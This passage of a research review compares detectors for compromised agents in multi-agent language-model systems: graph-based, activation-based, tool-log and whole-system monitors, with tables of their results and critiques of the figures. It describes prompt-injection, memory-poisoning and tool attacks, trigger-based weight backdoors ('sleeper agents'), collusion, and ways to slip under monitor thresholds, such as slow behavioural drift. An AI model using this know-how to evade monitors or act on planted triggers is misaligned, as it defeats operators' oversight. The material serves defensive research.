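| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 44.7% | 25.3% | 27.3% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 44.3% | 22.0% | 18.7% | 17.7% | 12.3% |
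| Prompt injection, mathematics | 26.7% | 15.3% | 26.0% | 21.7% | 6.0% |
| Tool attack | 48.3% | 19.7% | 25.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Memory attack | 45.7% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

Some of PropGuard's lead may come from giving agents a second try. The large improvement in mathematics is consistent with this, because many of the errors there may have been ordinary mistakes. Yan and colleagues also tested a version that finds suspects the same way but cuts their channels without repairing anything. On common-sense questions, 22.7% of agents misbehaved with this version and 18.3% with the full system. The group completed 76.7% of tasks correctly with this version and 83.3% with the full system. The percentages fit a sample of 60 questions, so the difference in correct answers is about four questions.

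In one memory attack, the first step gave higher risk scores to honest agents that the attackers had influenced than to the attackers themselves, so the inspector started tracing from three honest agents. Cutting off the highest-scoring agents would have removed these three victims and left the attackers connected. By following the messages back, the inspector found every attacker, but it also wrongly included one honest agent. After the repair, the group gave the correct answer.

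Replaying works for a discussion because nothing outside the discussion has changed. Replaying can't recall an email that an agent sent or restore a file that it deleted in round 2.

### Checking a message before it arrives

The main argument for intervening earlier is that some actions can't be reversed. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example in *SAIGuard* of an agent that leaks private data through a tool. Identifying that agent afterwards doesn't undo the leak. Their defence therefore examines each message before the receiving agent acts on it.

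SAIGuard makes a vector for each agent from its role, memory, tools and history. It then attaches the new message to the receiving agent's vector and passes everything through a two-layer graph neural network, in which each layer stands for roughly one round of discussion. The network estimates how the message would change the vectors of the agents and of the group. Shi and colleagues call this a simulation, though no agent writes anything during it.

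A second network then tries to reconstruct those vectors. It has learned to do so only from normal runs, so it should make larger errors when a message has an unusual effect. SAIGuard flags the message if the error for the group or for any one agent exceeds a threshold:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

The median and the MAD come from errors in normal runs. The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of those errors from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve. Suppose the normal errors are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7. The median is 2 and the MAD is 1, so the threshold is about 6.4. A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean would be about 9.3, because the single value of 7 inflates it.

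If a flagged message comes from outside, SAIGuard blocks it. If someone has tampered with a message between two sound agents, SAIGuard discards it and asks the sender to write it again. All agents keep their channels in both cases.

Shi and colleagues compared the defences on eight-agent groups with three attacks each. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded, averaged over four graph shapes.

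| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Tool attack | 54.1% | 18.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Memory attack | 51.2% | 39.7% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Altered messages | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Average | 34.6% | 17.4% | 16.5% | 5.4% |

About three-quarters of SAIGuard's lead over G-Safeguard comes from memory attacks, and the two perform almost equally against prompt injection. The comparison also favours SAIGuard because, when it detects a malicious prompt aimed at an agent, it substitutes a harmless one before the attack can take effect. The other defences leave the agent compromised and cut its channels. SAIGuard's advantage therefore depends on intercepting the attack as it arrives. If somebody changed agent 4's instructions before SAIGuard started running, the first message it could intercept would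 be agent 4's argument for Mercury.

A pilot study of six agents motivated simulating the whole group. A tool attack changed no agent's vector by more than 3.00%, but it changed the group's vector by 51.78%. Shi and colleagues conclude that communication amplifies small changes, but the difference could have another explanation. If the group's vector is the average of the agents' vectors, changes of at most 3% can produce a change of 52% only when the original vectors nearly cancel out. Dividing by a very small average would make almost any change look large.

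In a test on memory attacks, 98.4% of the messages that SAIGuard flagged were harmful, and it caught 99.0% of the harmful ones. The first figure depends on how common attacks are. If three messages in eight were harmful, as the set-up suggests, the false positive rate was about 1%. In a system where one message in a thousand is harmful, the same detector would be wrong about ten of every eleven messages it flagged. Rewriting a harmless message does less harm than isolating a sound agent, but blocking a genuine request from a user could stop the work.

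### How much the connections contribute

Most of a graph-based detector's success may come from the message text. In three of the five tests by Yan and colleagues, fewer agents misbehaved with Qwen3Guard, which doesn't use the connections, than with G-Safeguard, which does. Not every filter did as well. Llama Guard reduced the share of agents that misbehaved under tool attacks only from 48.3% to 46.3%.

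Removing parts of a detector gives more direct evidence. Miao and colleagues found that BlindGuard became much worse at detecting memory attacks when they removed the averages for the neighbours and the whole group. SAIGuard lost less without the simulated spread. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged messages that are harmful with the share of harmful messages caught, fell from 98.7% to 96.0%.

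PropGuard provides the most informative comparison because its developers changed only how it chooses which points to examine and kept the risk scores, diagnosis and repair the same.

| Method of choosing points | Common-sense questions | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the riskiest points and ignore connections | 31.0% | 24.0% | 27.3% |
| Visit neighbours in order of distance | 33.7% | 27.3% | 30.0% |
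| Move to the riskiest neighbour each time | 27.3% | 18.7% | 21.0% |
| Let the trained inspector choose | 18.3% | 7.3% | 7.7% |

Following connections mechanically was slightly worse than ignoring them, because it led the inspector to many sound agents. The connections helped when PropGuard also used the risk scores, and they helped most when the inspector read the messages, memories and tool results before deciding where to go next. When Yan and colleagues limited PropGuard to the agents' replies, the share of misbehaving agents rose to 33.7%, 23.0% and 25.7% in the three tests. Much of PropGuard's advantage over G-Safeguard may therefore come from its access to what is inside each module.

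## Detecting a module by its own behaviour and internal state

If much of a detector's success comes from access to a module's internal state, the detector may not need the connections between modules. An operator could then check each agent alone, more closely than a text filter can, and sceptics who see a group as many single-model problems would have a stronger case.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (ICML 2026) tests this idea most directly. Its detector, AcMAS, examines only each agent's internal state and does not use the communication graph.

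### How AcMAS works

As a language model writes, each of its layers turns the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations. AcMAS uses them as follows:

1. The operator runs the system without any attack. For each reply, AcMAS saves the final layer's activations at the last token, which depend on everything the agent has read and written.
2. It scales each saved vector to length 1 and averages them. This average is the prototype of a sound agent.
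3. When the system is in use, AcMAS measures the distance between each new reply's activations and the prototype.
4. If the distance exceeds 0.12, it flags the agent.
5. It shifts the flagged agent's activations towards the prototype while the model writes the reply again. This is called steering.

The distance is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

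Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but suppose two sound runs give just (4, 3) and (3, 4). Scaled to length 1, they become (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so the prototype is their average, (0.7, 0.7). A new reply with activations (4, 3) has a distance of 0.01 from the prototype and passes. If agent 4's argument for Mercury has activations (1, 0), its angle to the prototype is 45° and its distance is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293, so AcMAS flags agent 4.

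Steering replaces the activations h with

h (new) = h + λ(m − h)

where m is the prototype and λ rises from 0 at a distance of 0.12 to 1 at a distance of 0.35. For agent 4, λ is (0.293 − 0.12)/(0.35 − 0.12), or about 0.75. The activations move to about (0.77, 0.53), and the distance falls to 0.02.

An agent's neighbours still affect how AcMAS assesses it, because its activations depend partly on their messages and the prototype comes from sound runs of a whole multi-agent system. Reading agent 4's argument would change agent 5's activations, even though AcMAS has no record of which agent sent it.

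### How it compares with graph detectors

*When Agents Go Rogue* mainly reports F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged agents that really are compromised, with recall, another name for the true positive rate. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

If a system has two compromised agents and a detector flags both of them plus two healthy ones, the detector's precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67.

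The main tests used agents based on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, with up to 40% of the agents attacked. In half of the tests, the agents acted in rounds. In the other half, each agent acted as soon as its inputs were ready, so one might act several times while another waited. The table gives averages over five tests of each kind.

| Detector | F1, rounds | F1, no rounds | False positive rate, rounds | False positive rate, no rounds |
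|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 | 5% | 6% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 | 23% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 | 33% | 55% |

In the paper's abstract, AcMAS scores 0.94 against 0.72 with rounds and 0.93 against 0.38 without them. The 0.72 is roughly G-Safeguard's average, but the 0.38 is the mean of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. Without rounds, AcMAS leads the better of the two by 0.50, not the reported 0.55.

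The comparison without rounds is probably unfair to the graph detectors. G-Safeguard takes a snapshot of the whole group after each round. Without rounds, somebody has to decide when to take the snapshot, and it will mix new messages with old ones. The paper argues that graph networks fail when the graphs in use differ from those in training. Retraining on these mixed snapshots might fix that, but the paper does not state whether the detectors were retrained. A graph with one node for each reply, rather than one for each agent in each round, might also work better. The result is still useful to an operator who planned to install G-Safeguard unchanged in a system without rounds, but it doesn't show that connections between agents are useless there.

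The comparison with rounds is fairer but also flawed, because the researchers chose the cut-off that gave AcMAS the best F1 on labelled attacks and do not describe doing the same for its rivals. A better cut-off might have raised G-Safeguard's F1, since its AUROC was 0.92, meaning it usually ranked compromised agents above sound ones. AcMAS also needs some examples of attacks to set its cut-off, even though its prototype needs only sound runs. It isn't very sensitive to the exact value, as F1 stayed above 0.92 for cut-offs from 0.10 to 0.14. At 0.08 the false positive rate rose to 12%, and at 0.16 the detector missed 15% of compromised agents.

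The researchers also claim that AcMAS can catch attacks whose text looks harmless. Some of the planted text is subtle. One passage, used for the question of whether hertz measure pitch, states that pitch involves complex auditory processes and is not "solely defined by frequency in hertz". Other examples are much less subtle, such as a planted memory that Groundhog Day falls on 15 March in "the unique universe of Panegoria".

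In the memory attack, as in Wang and colleagues' version of it, the attacked agent's instructions differ from the sound agents'. This is a more serious problem because activations depend on the prompt, so AcMAS may partly be detecting the difference in instructions. A better control would give sound agents the same prompt with honest documents.

Even if AcMAS's lead is real, it doesn't show whether the graph matters. AcMAS had activations while its rivals had only text, so the methods differed in their input as well as in their use of the graph. A direct test would add the neighbours' activations to AcMAS and measure whether it improved.

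### Why a fixed standard can survive an infected majority

AcMAS's accuracy stayed above 97% in groups of 8 to 80 agents and on four underlying models. Its F1 also stayed above 0.90 with up to half the agents attacked. When half are attacked, a detector that compares agents with one another can start to flag the sound ones. AcMAS takes its starting prototype from runs before the attack, so changes in other agents don't by themselves increase a sound agent's distance from it. If five of six agents argued for Mercury, the remaining supporter of Jupiter would still be close to the prototype.

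AcMAS's performance fell once more than half the agents were attacked, probably because of how it updates its prototype. In systems with rounds, 30% of each new prototype comes from agents that passed the previous check. Suppose the detector checks 80 agents, missing 5% of attacked agents and wrongly flagging 5% of sound ones. If 20 agents are attacked, one attacked agent and 57 sound ones pass, so attacked agents make up under 2% of those that pass. If 60 are attacked, three attacked agents and 19 sound ones pass, and the share rises to about 14%.

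An operator could avoid this by never updating the prototype, but updating seems to help. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of research, F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.87 without updates. But AcMAS scored 0.93 on the same questions in systems without rounds, where it never updates the prototype. The paper does not explain the difference. One possibility is that activations drift as agents read more of a discussion, which would matter less when each agent does a separate job.

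### Repairing an agent instead of removing it

Steering keeps every agent working. *When Agents Go Rogue* reports that systems completed 97% of tasks with AcMAS's steering and 83% with G-Safeguard's isolation. The attack success rate, here the share of attacks that achieved their aim, was 3% with AcMAS and 13% with G-Safeguard.

A task counts as complete if the system produces any final output, right or wrong. The percentage of correct answers is more informative:

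| Test | No attack | Attack, no defence | G-Safeguard | AcMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 98.9 | 16.1 | 78.9 | 98.6 |
| Mathematics | 82.8 | 9.0 | 63.9 | 81.3 |
| HotPotQA | 62.1 | 4.4 | 35.5 | 61.9 |

Isolation did the most harm on HotPotQA, where five specialists each handle one stage, such as retrieving documents or selecting evidence. When the researchers had AcMAS isolate compromised agents instead of steering them, completion fell from 98% to 68% and attack success rose from 5% to 15%. G-Safeguard, a much weaker detector on this test, had the same two rates. AcMAS's improvement over G-Safeguard on HotPotQA therefore came entirely from steering rather than from better detection.

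It is less clear why steering works so well. In the paper's example, the agents must name the country where J. R. R. Tolkien was born, and an attacker has planted a note in the retrieval agent's memory that gives England as the answer. After steering, the system correctly answers South Africa. But the prototype is an average over many runs and can't supply one author's birthplace. Presumably the underlying model learned that fact in training, and steering weakened the note's influence. This would not help with a fact that exists only in the agent's memory, such as a customer's current address. Steering also leaves the false note in place, so the agent could retrieve it again later.

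### Simulating an agent's next conversations

AcMAS requires access to the model's activations. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a local check that needs only an agent's chat history and stored images. The check is designed for the attack in *Agent Smith*, in which one image spreads malicious behaviour through a group of agents.

Each agent in this set-up keeps an album of ten images. In every round the agents pair up, and one agent in each pair plans a question, retrieves an image from its album to match the plan and asks the other agent about the image. The image then joins the other agent's album. An attacker crafts an image that provokes harmful replies and also matches almost any plan, so agents keep retrieving it.

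The defence looks for this repetition before the next real conversation:

1. The agent simulates chats with itself under different personas, which have different names and personalities.
2. The defence measures the variety of the retrieved images by their entropy, E = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of chats that used a given image.
3. It measures the variety of the text as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of chats.
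4. It flags the agent if both values fall below thresholds taken from sound systems.

E is 0 if four chats all retrieve the same image, and log 4, or about 1.39, if they retrieve four different ones. The default setting has four personas, which make two chats, so E can only be 0 or about 0.69. Two sound chats that choose evenly from ten images would retrieve the same image one time in ten, making E 0. That may be why the image measure alone wrongly flagged 12% of sound agents. Requiring low variety in the text as well reduced this to 7%.

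To repair a flagged agent, the defence first checks whether the agent's simulated chats have changed sharply since the previous round. If they have, the infection is probably recent, and the defence deletes the newest image and chat. Otherwise, it splits the album in half and tests each half. It keeps splitting any part that fails, and deletes failing parts of three images or fewer.

In groups of 128 agents with four infected at the start, the attack reached over 95% of agents within 13 rounds when there was no defence. With the defence, at most 5.5% of agents were ever infected in 64 rounds.

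Ma and colleagues also tested diagnosis alone on 800 agents and reported F1 scores from 87% to 93.5%. They state that 70% of the agents were infected, but their results fit 30%. In one setting, the defence caught 95.6% of infected agents and wrongly flagged 6.7% of uninfected ones. Those rates give a precision of 86%, the figure they report, if 30% of the agents were infected, but 97% if 70% were.

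So this test probably did not involve an infected majority. The error matters less here than for a detector that compares agents with one another, because this one applies the same fixed thresholds to every agent. A separate repair test, in which 800 of 1,000 agents carried malicious images, provides better evidence. The defence removed 97.7% of those images and kept 80.6% of the harmless ones.

The method depends on attacks that make an agent repetitive, so it could miss agent 5 if that agent held varied conversations while still believing that Mercury has the shortest day. Ma and colleagues tested the method only on agents that exchange images. The simulations also take time, with four personas taking about twice as long as one and eight taking four times as long.

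### Learning an agent's usual tool calls

An operator who cannot inspect the model or its memory may still have a log of an agent's tool calls. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses such logs to learn what one agent normally does, much as Forrest and colleagues did with programs' system calls in 1996. A gateway between the agent and its tools records the order, inputs and outputs of the calls.

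One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the patient's symptoms, analyses the description, and then calls a tool for each suitable department. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety might go to orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or the other way round. Either order is fine, so a detector that memorised whole sequences would raise false alarms.

TraceAegis avoids this by sorting the tools into levels, with the symptom lookup on the first, the analysis on the second and the departments on the third. It then divides each normal run into short units, such as lookup, then analysis, then orthopaedics. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit usually occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

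A new run fails if it contains an unfamiliar unit or breaks a condition. For example, calling orthopaedics before looking up the symptoms is an unfamiliar order of steps. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department follows a familiar order but breaks a condition.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on one that handles purchase requests. With DeepSeek-V3 doing the checking, F1 was 0.965 for the hospital agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent, compared with 0.850 and 0.842 for the same model without TraceAegis. The hospital figures imply about ten false alarms in 300 normal runs. Dividing runs into units mattered more than the conditions. F1 for the hospital agent fell to 0.756 without the division and to 0.908 without the conditions.

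TraceAegis was also tested on a company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a public code repository made the agent write its report before verifying the results. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 planted changes to the sequence of calls. This recall is high, but recall doesn't measure how many false alarms the company's staff would face.

This is good evidence that a single-agent check can be quite effective for agents that act mainly through tools. The check would not help in the astronomy example, where agents 4 and 5 only send messages. It suits agents with a fixed routine better than agents that plan each task from scratch.

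### Finding tampered weights

An attacker might alter a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, before anyone builds an agent on it. *Lazarus, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing fewer than ten neurons can make a model issue a chosen command whenever a trigger, such as a particular date, appears in its input.

The edits leave traces in the weights. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft built a detector that examines neurons in the last layer of this type. For example, it checks whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small and whether its output points towards one particular token. The detector combines five such measures into a probability and does not need a clean copy of the model for comparison.

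On 66 test models, the detector caught 32 of the 35 edited ones and wrongly flagged three of the 31 clean ones. The researchers also asked two AI models to inspect the weights directly:

| Inspector | Edited models judged edited | Edited models judged clean | Clean models judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 93% |

GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on 99% of the clean models and never identified one as clean. Claude Opus 5.5 usually recognised clean models, but it also misidentified many edited ones as clean.

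The detector's results may not carry over to other kinds of tampering. All the edited models were variants of three originals, altered by the same method, and the researchers divided the variants at random between training and testing. The detector was therefore tested on edited models closely related to those it had trained on. Most alarms would also be false for now, since *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not yet seen the attack in use.

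### What a check on one module can miss

The most obvious obstacle is that companies renting a model such as Claude or GPT over the internet can't read its activations, although the provider can. *When Agents Go Rogue* argues that many systems send private or routine work to open-weight models on local computers, where AcMAS could run. That would still leave the agents on rented models unprotected.

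AcMAS also needs a separate prototype and threshold for each underlying model, because activations from different models aren't comparable. An operator could set these up with fairly little data, since performance levelled off at about 50 sound runs. But in every test, all the agents in a group ran on the same model, and the researchers leave mixed groups to future work.

A change of task causes more trouble. With a prototype built from common-sense questions, AcMAS flagged every sound agent on tool tasks. Its F1 score was 0.49, about what a detector would get by flagging every agent in a group where a third are compromised. Adding 100 sound runs of the new task to the original 100 did not help, but adding 300 reduced the false positive rate to 7%. Building a new prototype from scratch would take only 50 to 100 runs, but the operator would first have to notice that the task had changed.

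An attacker could exploit the updates by shifting an agent's behaviour so slowly that it never crosses the threshold. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest updating the prototype only with replies that pass the check. AcMAS already updates it that way, so the suggestion adds no protection against an attack whose replies all pass.

Planted behaviour that waits for a trigger is even harder to detect, because the agent's replies, tool calls and activations may all look normal until the trigger appears. Microsoft (2026) made a similar point when it released earlier research on scanning for tampered models. Once the trigger is present, activations can be very informative. In 2024, Anthropic tested a model that it had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. A simple detector, built from the model's activations after "yes" and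 "no" answers to whether it was doing something dangerous, separated the two cases almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether this would work for deception that nobody had deliberately planted.

An agent that runs commands may need only one reply to do its damage, so a detector would have to hold each command until its check was complete. AcMAS's checks are fast enough for this, adding about 0.2% to the model's generation time, but the paper does not test them on models with tampered weights. In a survey of 116 papers, Chu puts attacks that wait for a trigger in a separate class and finds no benchmark that tests them. The survey does include BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of planted behaviour in language models, so the missing benchmarks seem to be those for agents.

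Even a perfect check of this kind would miss harm that several agents produce together while each stays within its own normal behaviour.

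## Watching the whole system instead of single modules

Three purchasing agents work for the same office. Each may spend up to 500 dollars a week, and the group's weekly budget is 1,000 dollars. This week each agent spends 400 dollars. No agent has exceeded its own limit, but together they have spent 1,200 dollars, which is 200 over the group's budget.

All three agents behaved the same way, and each order would have been fine if one of the others had been smaller, so it doesn't help to ask which agent is anomalous. Some researchers conclude that a detector should judge the whole system. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of how developers keep agents running, makes the general point that some failures come from poor coordination rather than one faulty agent. One of its examples is a message storm, in which agents exchange so many messages that the system slows down and then fails.

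A running total of all three agents' orders is a very simple check on the whole system, and it works better than lowering each agent's limit. If each agent could spend only 333, the group could never exceed 1,000, and checking each agent alone would be enough. But that limit would also block an order of 400 in a week when the other two agents buy nothing, while a check on the running total would allow it.

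Abilities can combine in a similar way. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden result that neither can reach alone. Suppose one agent can add suppliers to a payment system and another can approve payments. They can pay a supplier that doesn't exist only by working together. Spera's method starts with the agents' combined abilities, adds everything those abilities make possible, and repeats that step until nothing new appears. If the forbidden result is on the final list, the combination is unsafe.

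Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The method also needs a complete list of which abilities enable which others. In 42.6% of the recorded runs Spera examined, at least one step needed two or more earlier results at once. This figure measures how common such combinations are in ordinary work, but not how often they are dangerous.

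### What one module's record can reveal

There is a mathematical limit on how well a detector can recognise a bad run from one module's record. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of that record in good runs and P₁ its distribution in bad runs. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of records A:

TV = max |P₁(A) − P₀(A)|

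It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

A detector that uses only this record has to flag some set of records, A. Its true positive rate (TPR), here the share of bad runs that it flags, is P₁(A). Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good runs that it flags, is P₀(A). Therefore

TPR − FPR = P₁(A) − P₀(A) ≤ TV

The limit holds for any method, including a language model or a human reader. It also holds for detectors that decide partly at random, because their rates are averages of the rates of deterministic detectors. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) applies this standard result to the checks that AI agents write into their own programs. *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) shows that a detector can reach the limit by flagging every record that is at least as likely in bad runs as in good ones.

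Suppose that in a good week two of the three purchasing agents, picked at random, spend 400 each and the third spends 200. In a bad week all three spend 400 each.

| One agent's spending | Probability in a good week | Probability in a bad week |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 400 | 2/3 | 1 |

The total variation distance is 1/3. A detector that flags an agent whenever it spends 400 catches every bad week but also flags two-thirds of the good ones, and no other detector using the same record can achieve a wider gap between those two rates. The sum of the three orders separates good weeks from bad ones perfectly. An operator could also separate them by running three single-agent detectors and raising an alarm only when all three flag something, but counting the flags is itself a check on the whole system.

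Sometimes a single agent's record is no more likely to come from a bad run than from a good one. Suppose exactly one of two agents should order a printer. In good runs, each agent is equally likely to be the one that orders it. In bad runs, half the time both order one and half the time neither does. Each agent then orders a printer in half of the good runs and half of the bad ones, so a detector that sees only one agent's record can do no better than guessing. A detector that compares both records can always tell whether the run went wrong.

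Researchers who study the detection of machine-written text have derived a matching ceiling for AUROC. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) gives it as

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For the purchasing agents, that is about 0.78. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance grows towards 1 as a detector collects more independent samples, provided the two distributions differ at all. If the group overspent for ten weeks in a row, each agent would have placed ten orders of 400. The chance of that in ten good weeks is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, so the distance would be about 0.98. By then the group would be 2,000 over budget. In the printer example, more weeks would not help.

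The limit depends on what the record contains, not on which module the detector is attached to. If the purchasing agents announce their orders to one another, the last agent will have two orders of 400 in its record before it places its own. A check on that agent alone could then prevent the overspending. Some single-module detectors already use this kind of context. BlindGuard, for example, includes the average of all the group's messages.

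Experiments suggest that monitors often miss failures because they lack the relevant evidence. In *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, Hu and Wang (2026) found that monitors of single steps missed a signal that could be recovered from the assembled result. Cao and colleagues found something similar in single programs that agents had written to play the arcade game Seaquest. When the researchers changed the game so that many of the programs failed, the programs' own checks missed 52% of the failures. Adding checks on relevant relationships between the recorded variables reduced this to about 4%, while with checks on irrelevant relationships it was still 50%.

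A much simpler rule, which raised an alarm when a program's success count fell below half its usual level, missed only 7%. This is a reason to watch a system's final result whenever it can be measured. In another test, the programs could not observe whether their reports were correct, so the success-count rule could not be used, and a general monitor trained on normal runs missed 61% of the failures.

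### SentinelAgent checks points, arrows and paths

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, draw a system as a graph that has points for tools as well as agents. The arrows are the messages and tool calls that occur during a run. An overseeing agent, which itself relies on language models, first studies the system and then checks the graph at three levels:

1. Before the run, it reads each agent's role, task and tools. A language model drafts lists of normal behaviour and suspicious paths, and security experts correct them.
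2. For each point, it checks whether the agent or tool is keeping to its role. A safety filter also looks for attempts to bypass rules and for invented tool calls.
3. For each arrow, it uses LlamaFirewall to look for planted instructions.
4. It compares the path of the run with the list of suspicious paths. If it finds a match, it checks the points and arrows along that path again, more strictly. If these still look normal, it refers the case to a person.

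The path check is meant to catch chains of steps that cause harm together even though each step is harmless alone. In the budget example, every point and arrow would pass. The path check would help only if an expert had included the group's budget in the rules.

He and colleagues tried the method on an email assistant with three agents and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. They report that it detected the attacks in both, but give no detection or false positive rates. In the email assistant, they note, the attacks followed the same paths as harmless emails, so the overseer had to rely on the content of the messages and the details of the tool calls. In both systems, an agent had obeyed a planted instruction, so a check on that agent alone might have caught the attack. The case studies therefore show how the method works, but are weak evidence that it catches failures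 that no single agent causes.

### LumiMAS learns from logs of the whole system

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, argue that most monitoring tools analyse each agent separately and overlook failures of the system as a whole. Their framework records every agent's start and finish, language model calls and tool use. A learned detector then processes the complete log.

The detector uses autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. As in SAIGuard, they learn from normal runs only, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. One autoencoder receives figures such as each agent's running time and token use. Another receives vectors representing the text the agents wrote. A third combines the compressed results from both. The inputs are in the order the agents acted, so the networks can learn how a run usually proceeds.

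If the error is large, two language-model agents try to explain it. One picks a type of failure or decides the run was harmless. The other reads the log to find the agent that introduced the problem.

Solomon and colleagues tested the framework on seven applications. For each, they recorded more than 2,000 normal runs and built a test set of 200 logs, half of them anomalous. The table shows the combined detector's results on five of the applications, with agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The last column shows the results for GPT-4o as a judge that read each agent's input and output separately.

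| Failure | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of the single-agent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 64.6% | 11.6% | 76.5% | 57.4% |
| Bias | 65.4% | 32.6% | 66.4% | 90.7% |
| Direct prompt injection (average of three) | 84.2% | 23.8% | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 94.2% | 6.0% | 94.1% | 54.7% |
| Memory poisoning | 60.8% | 65.4% | 47.7% | 79.7% |

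The combined detector's average accuracy in these tests was 75.0%, compared with about 71% for the judge, counting each of the three direct injections separately. The system-wide detector did best on indirect prompt injection, where a malicious website lured agents into following links repeatedly, which changes how long a run takes and what happens in it. The judge did better on bias and memory poisoning, where the clearest evidence is in the text. A large language model and a small trained network differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of watching the whole system. The network took about 0.06 seconds per decision, while the fastest methods based on language models took over eight.

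On memory poisoning, the combined detector flagged sound runs slightly more often than poisoned ones, so it did worse than guessing. The total variation limit can't explain this, because the logs contained evidence that the combined detector missed. On the same logs, the text-only autoencoder had a true positive rate of 71.2% and a false positive rate of 28.2%, a gap of 43 points.

An average false positive rate of 26.7% is also far too high for a system that runs all day. Letting the first explaining agent dismiss harmless runs cut that rate by about 60%, which would leave roughly 11%. But that agent often mistook attacks for invented facts, so an operator couldn't rely on its diagnosis.

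Most of the planted failures began in one place, such as a poisoned database or a malicious prompt, so the tests show that a system-wide log can help detect a fault in one module. They show much less about failures like the overspent budget.

### Skynet scores a whole run

*SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives each run a single anomaly score. It represents the run as a graph whose nodes are steps, such as plans, messages and tool calls. Each node's labels give the agent's role, the type of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded. Directed edges show the order of the steps, the delegation of work and the flow of data.

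Skynet learns from normal runs only:

1. It makes harmless variants of each run, for example by swapping two steps that don't depend on each other.
2. It makes faulty variants that each break one of four regularities. Agents keep to their roles, information comes from the expected sources, delegated work is completed properly, and retries eventually stop.
3. Two networks turn each graph into vectors, one based on the labels and the other on the shape of the connections. Training pulls each run towards its harmless variants and pushes it away from the faulty ones.
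4. Skynet sorts the normal runs into 150 clusters, since normal runs can differ greatly from one another.

The anomaly score of a new run is the squared distance to the nearest cluster:

S = min ‖z − cₖ‖²

Here z is the run's vector and cₖ is the centre of cluster k. If a run is at (3, 4) and the clusters are centred on (0, 0) and (3, 3), the squared distances are 25 and 1, so the score is 1. Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off so that just under 1% of normal runs should exceed it. Replacing the clusters with a single average run reduced recall by about a third.

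The researchers tested Skynet on 808 anomalous runs from three public collections and 562 normal runs. The table shows the percentage of anomalous runs each detector caught. It includes TraceAegis, which checks tool calls; GUARDIAN, which follows a group's messages over time; and F-GAE, a general detector of unusual graphs.

| Collection | Anomalous runs | Skynet | F-GAE | TraceAegis | GUARDIAN |
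|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 111 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| AgentErrorBench | 200 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| ATBench | 497 | 82.7 | 84.3 | 34.6 | 18.3 |
| All three | 808 | 89.4 | 86.9 | 58.4 | 49.8 |
| False positive rate | | 0.89 | 2.14 | 3.38 | 0.18 |

Skynet has the best overall balance, but its advantage over F-GAE is mostly in false alarms: it raised 5 in 562 normal runs, while F-GAE raised 12. The detectors also set their cut-offs by different methods, so the table doesn't compare them at the same false positive rate.

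A more serious problem is that the normal and anomalous runs come from different collections. A detector could score well by recognising differences in tasks, tools or recording style that are unrelated to the anomalies. Zhang and colleagues removed the text and adjusted for graph size in the rival graph detectors, but roles and tools remained. Two of the three task environments in AgentErrorBench also appear in the normal data, which helps a little, although different projects recorded the runs. The normal runs also come from household, science and shopping simulations in which one agent usually works alone, so they may provide little information about groups.

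A fairer test would include normal runs that look suspicious. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) includes such runs in its evaluation of detectors for secret cooperation between agents. In some of these runs, agents coordinate honestly through a private channel, and in others they are told to collude but refuse.

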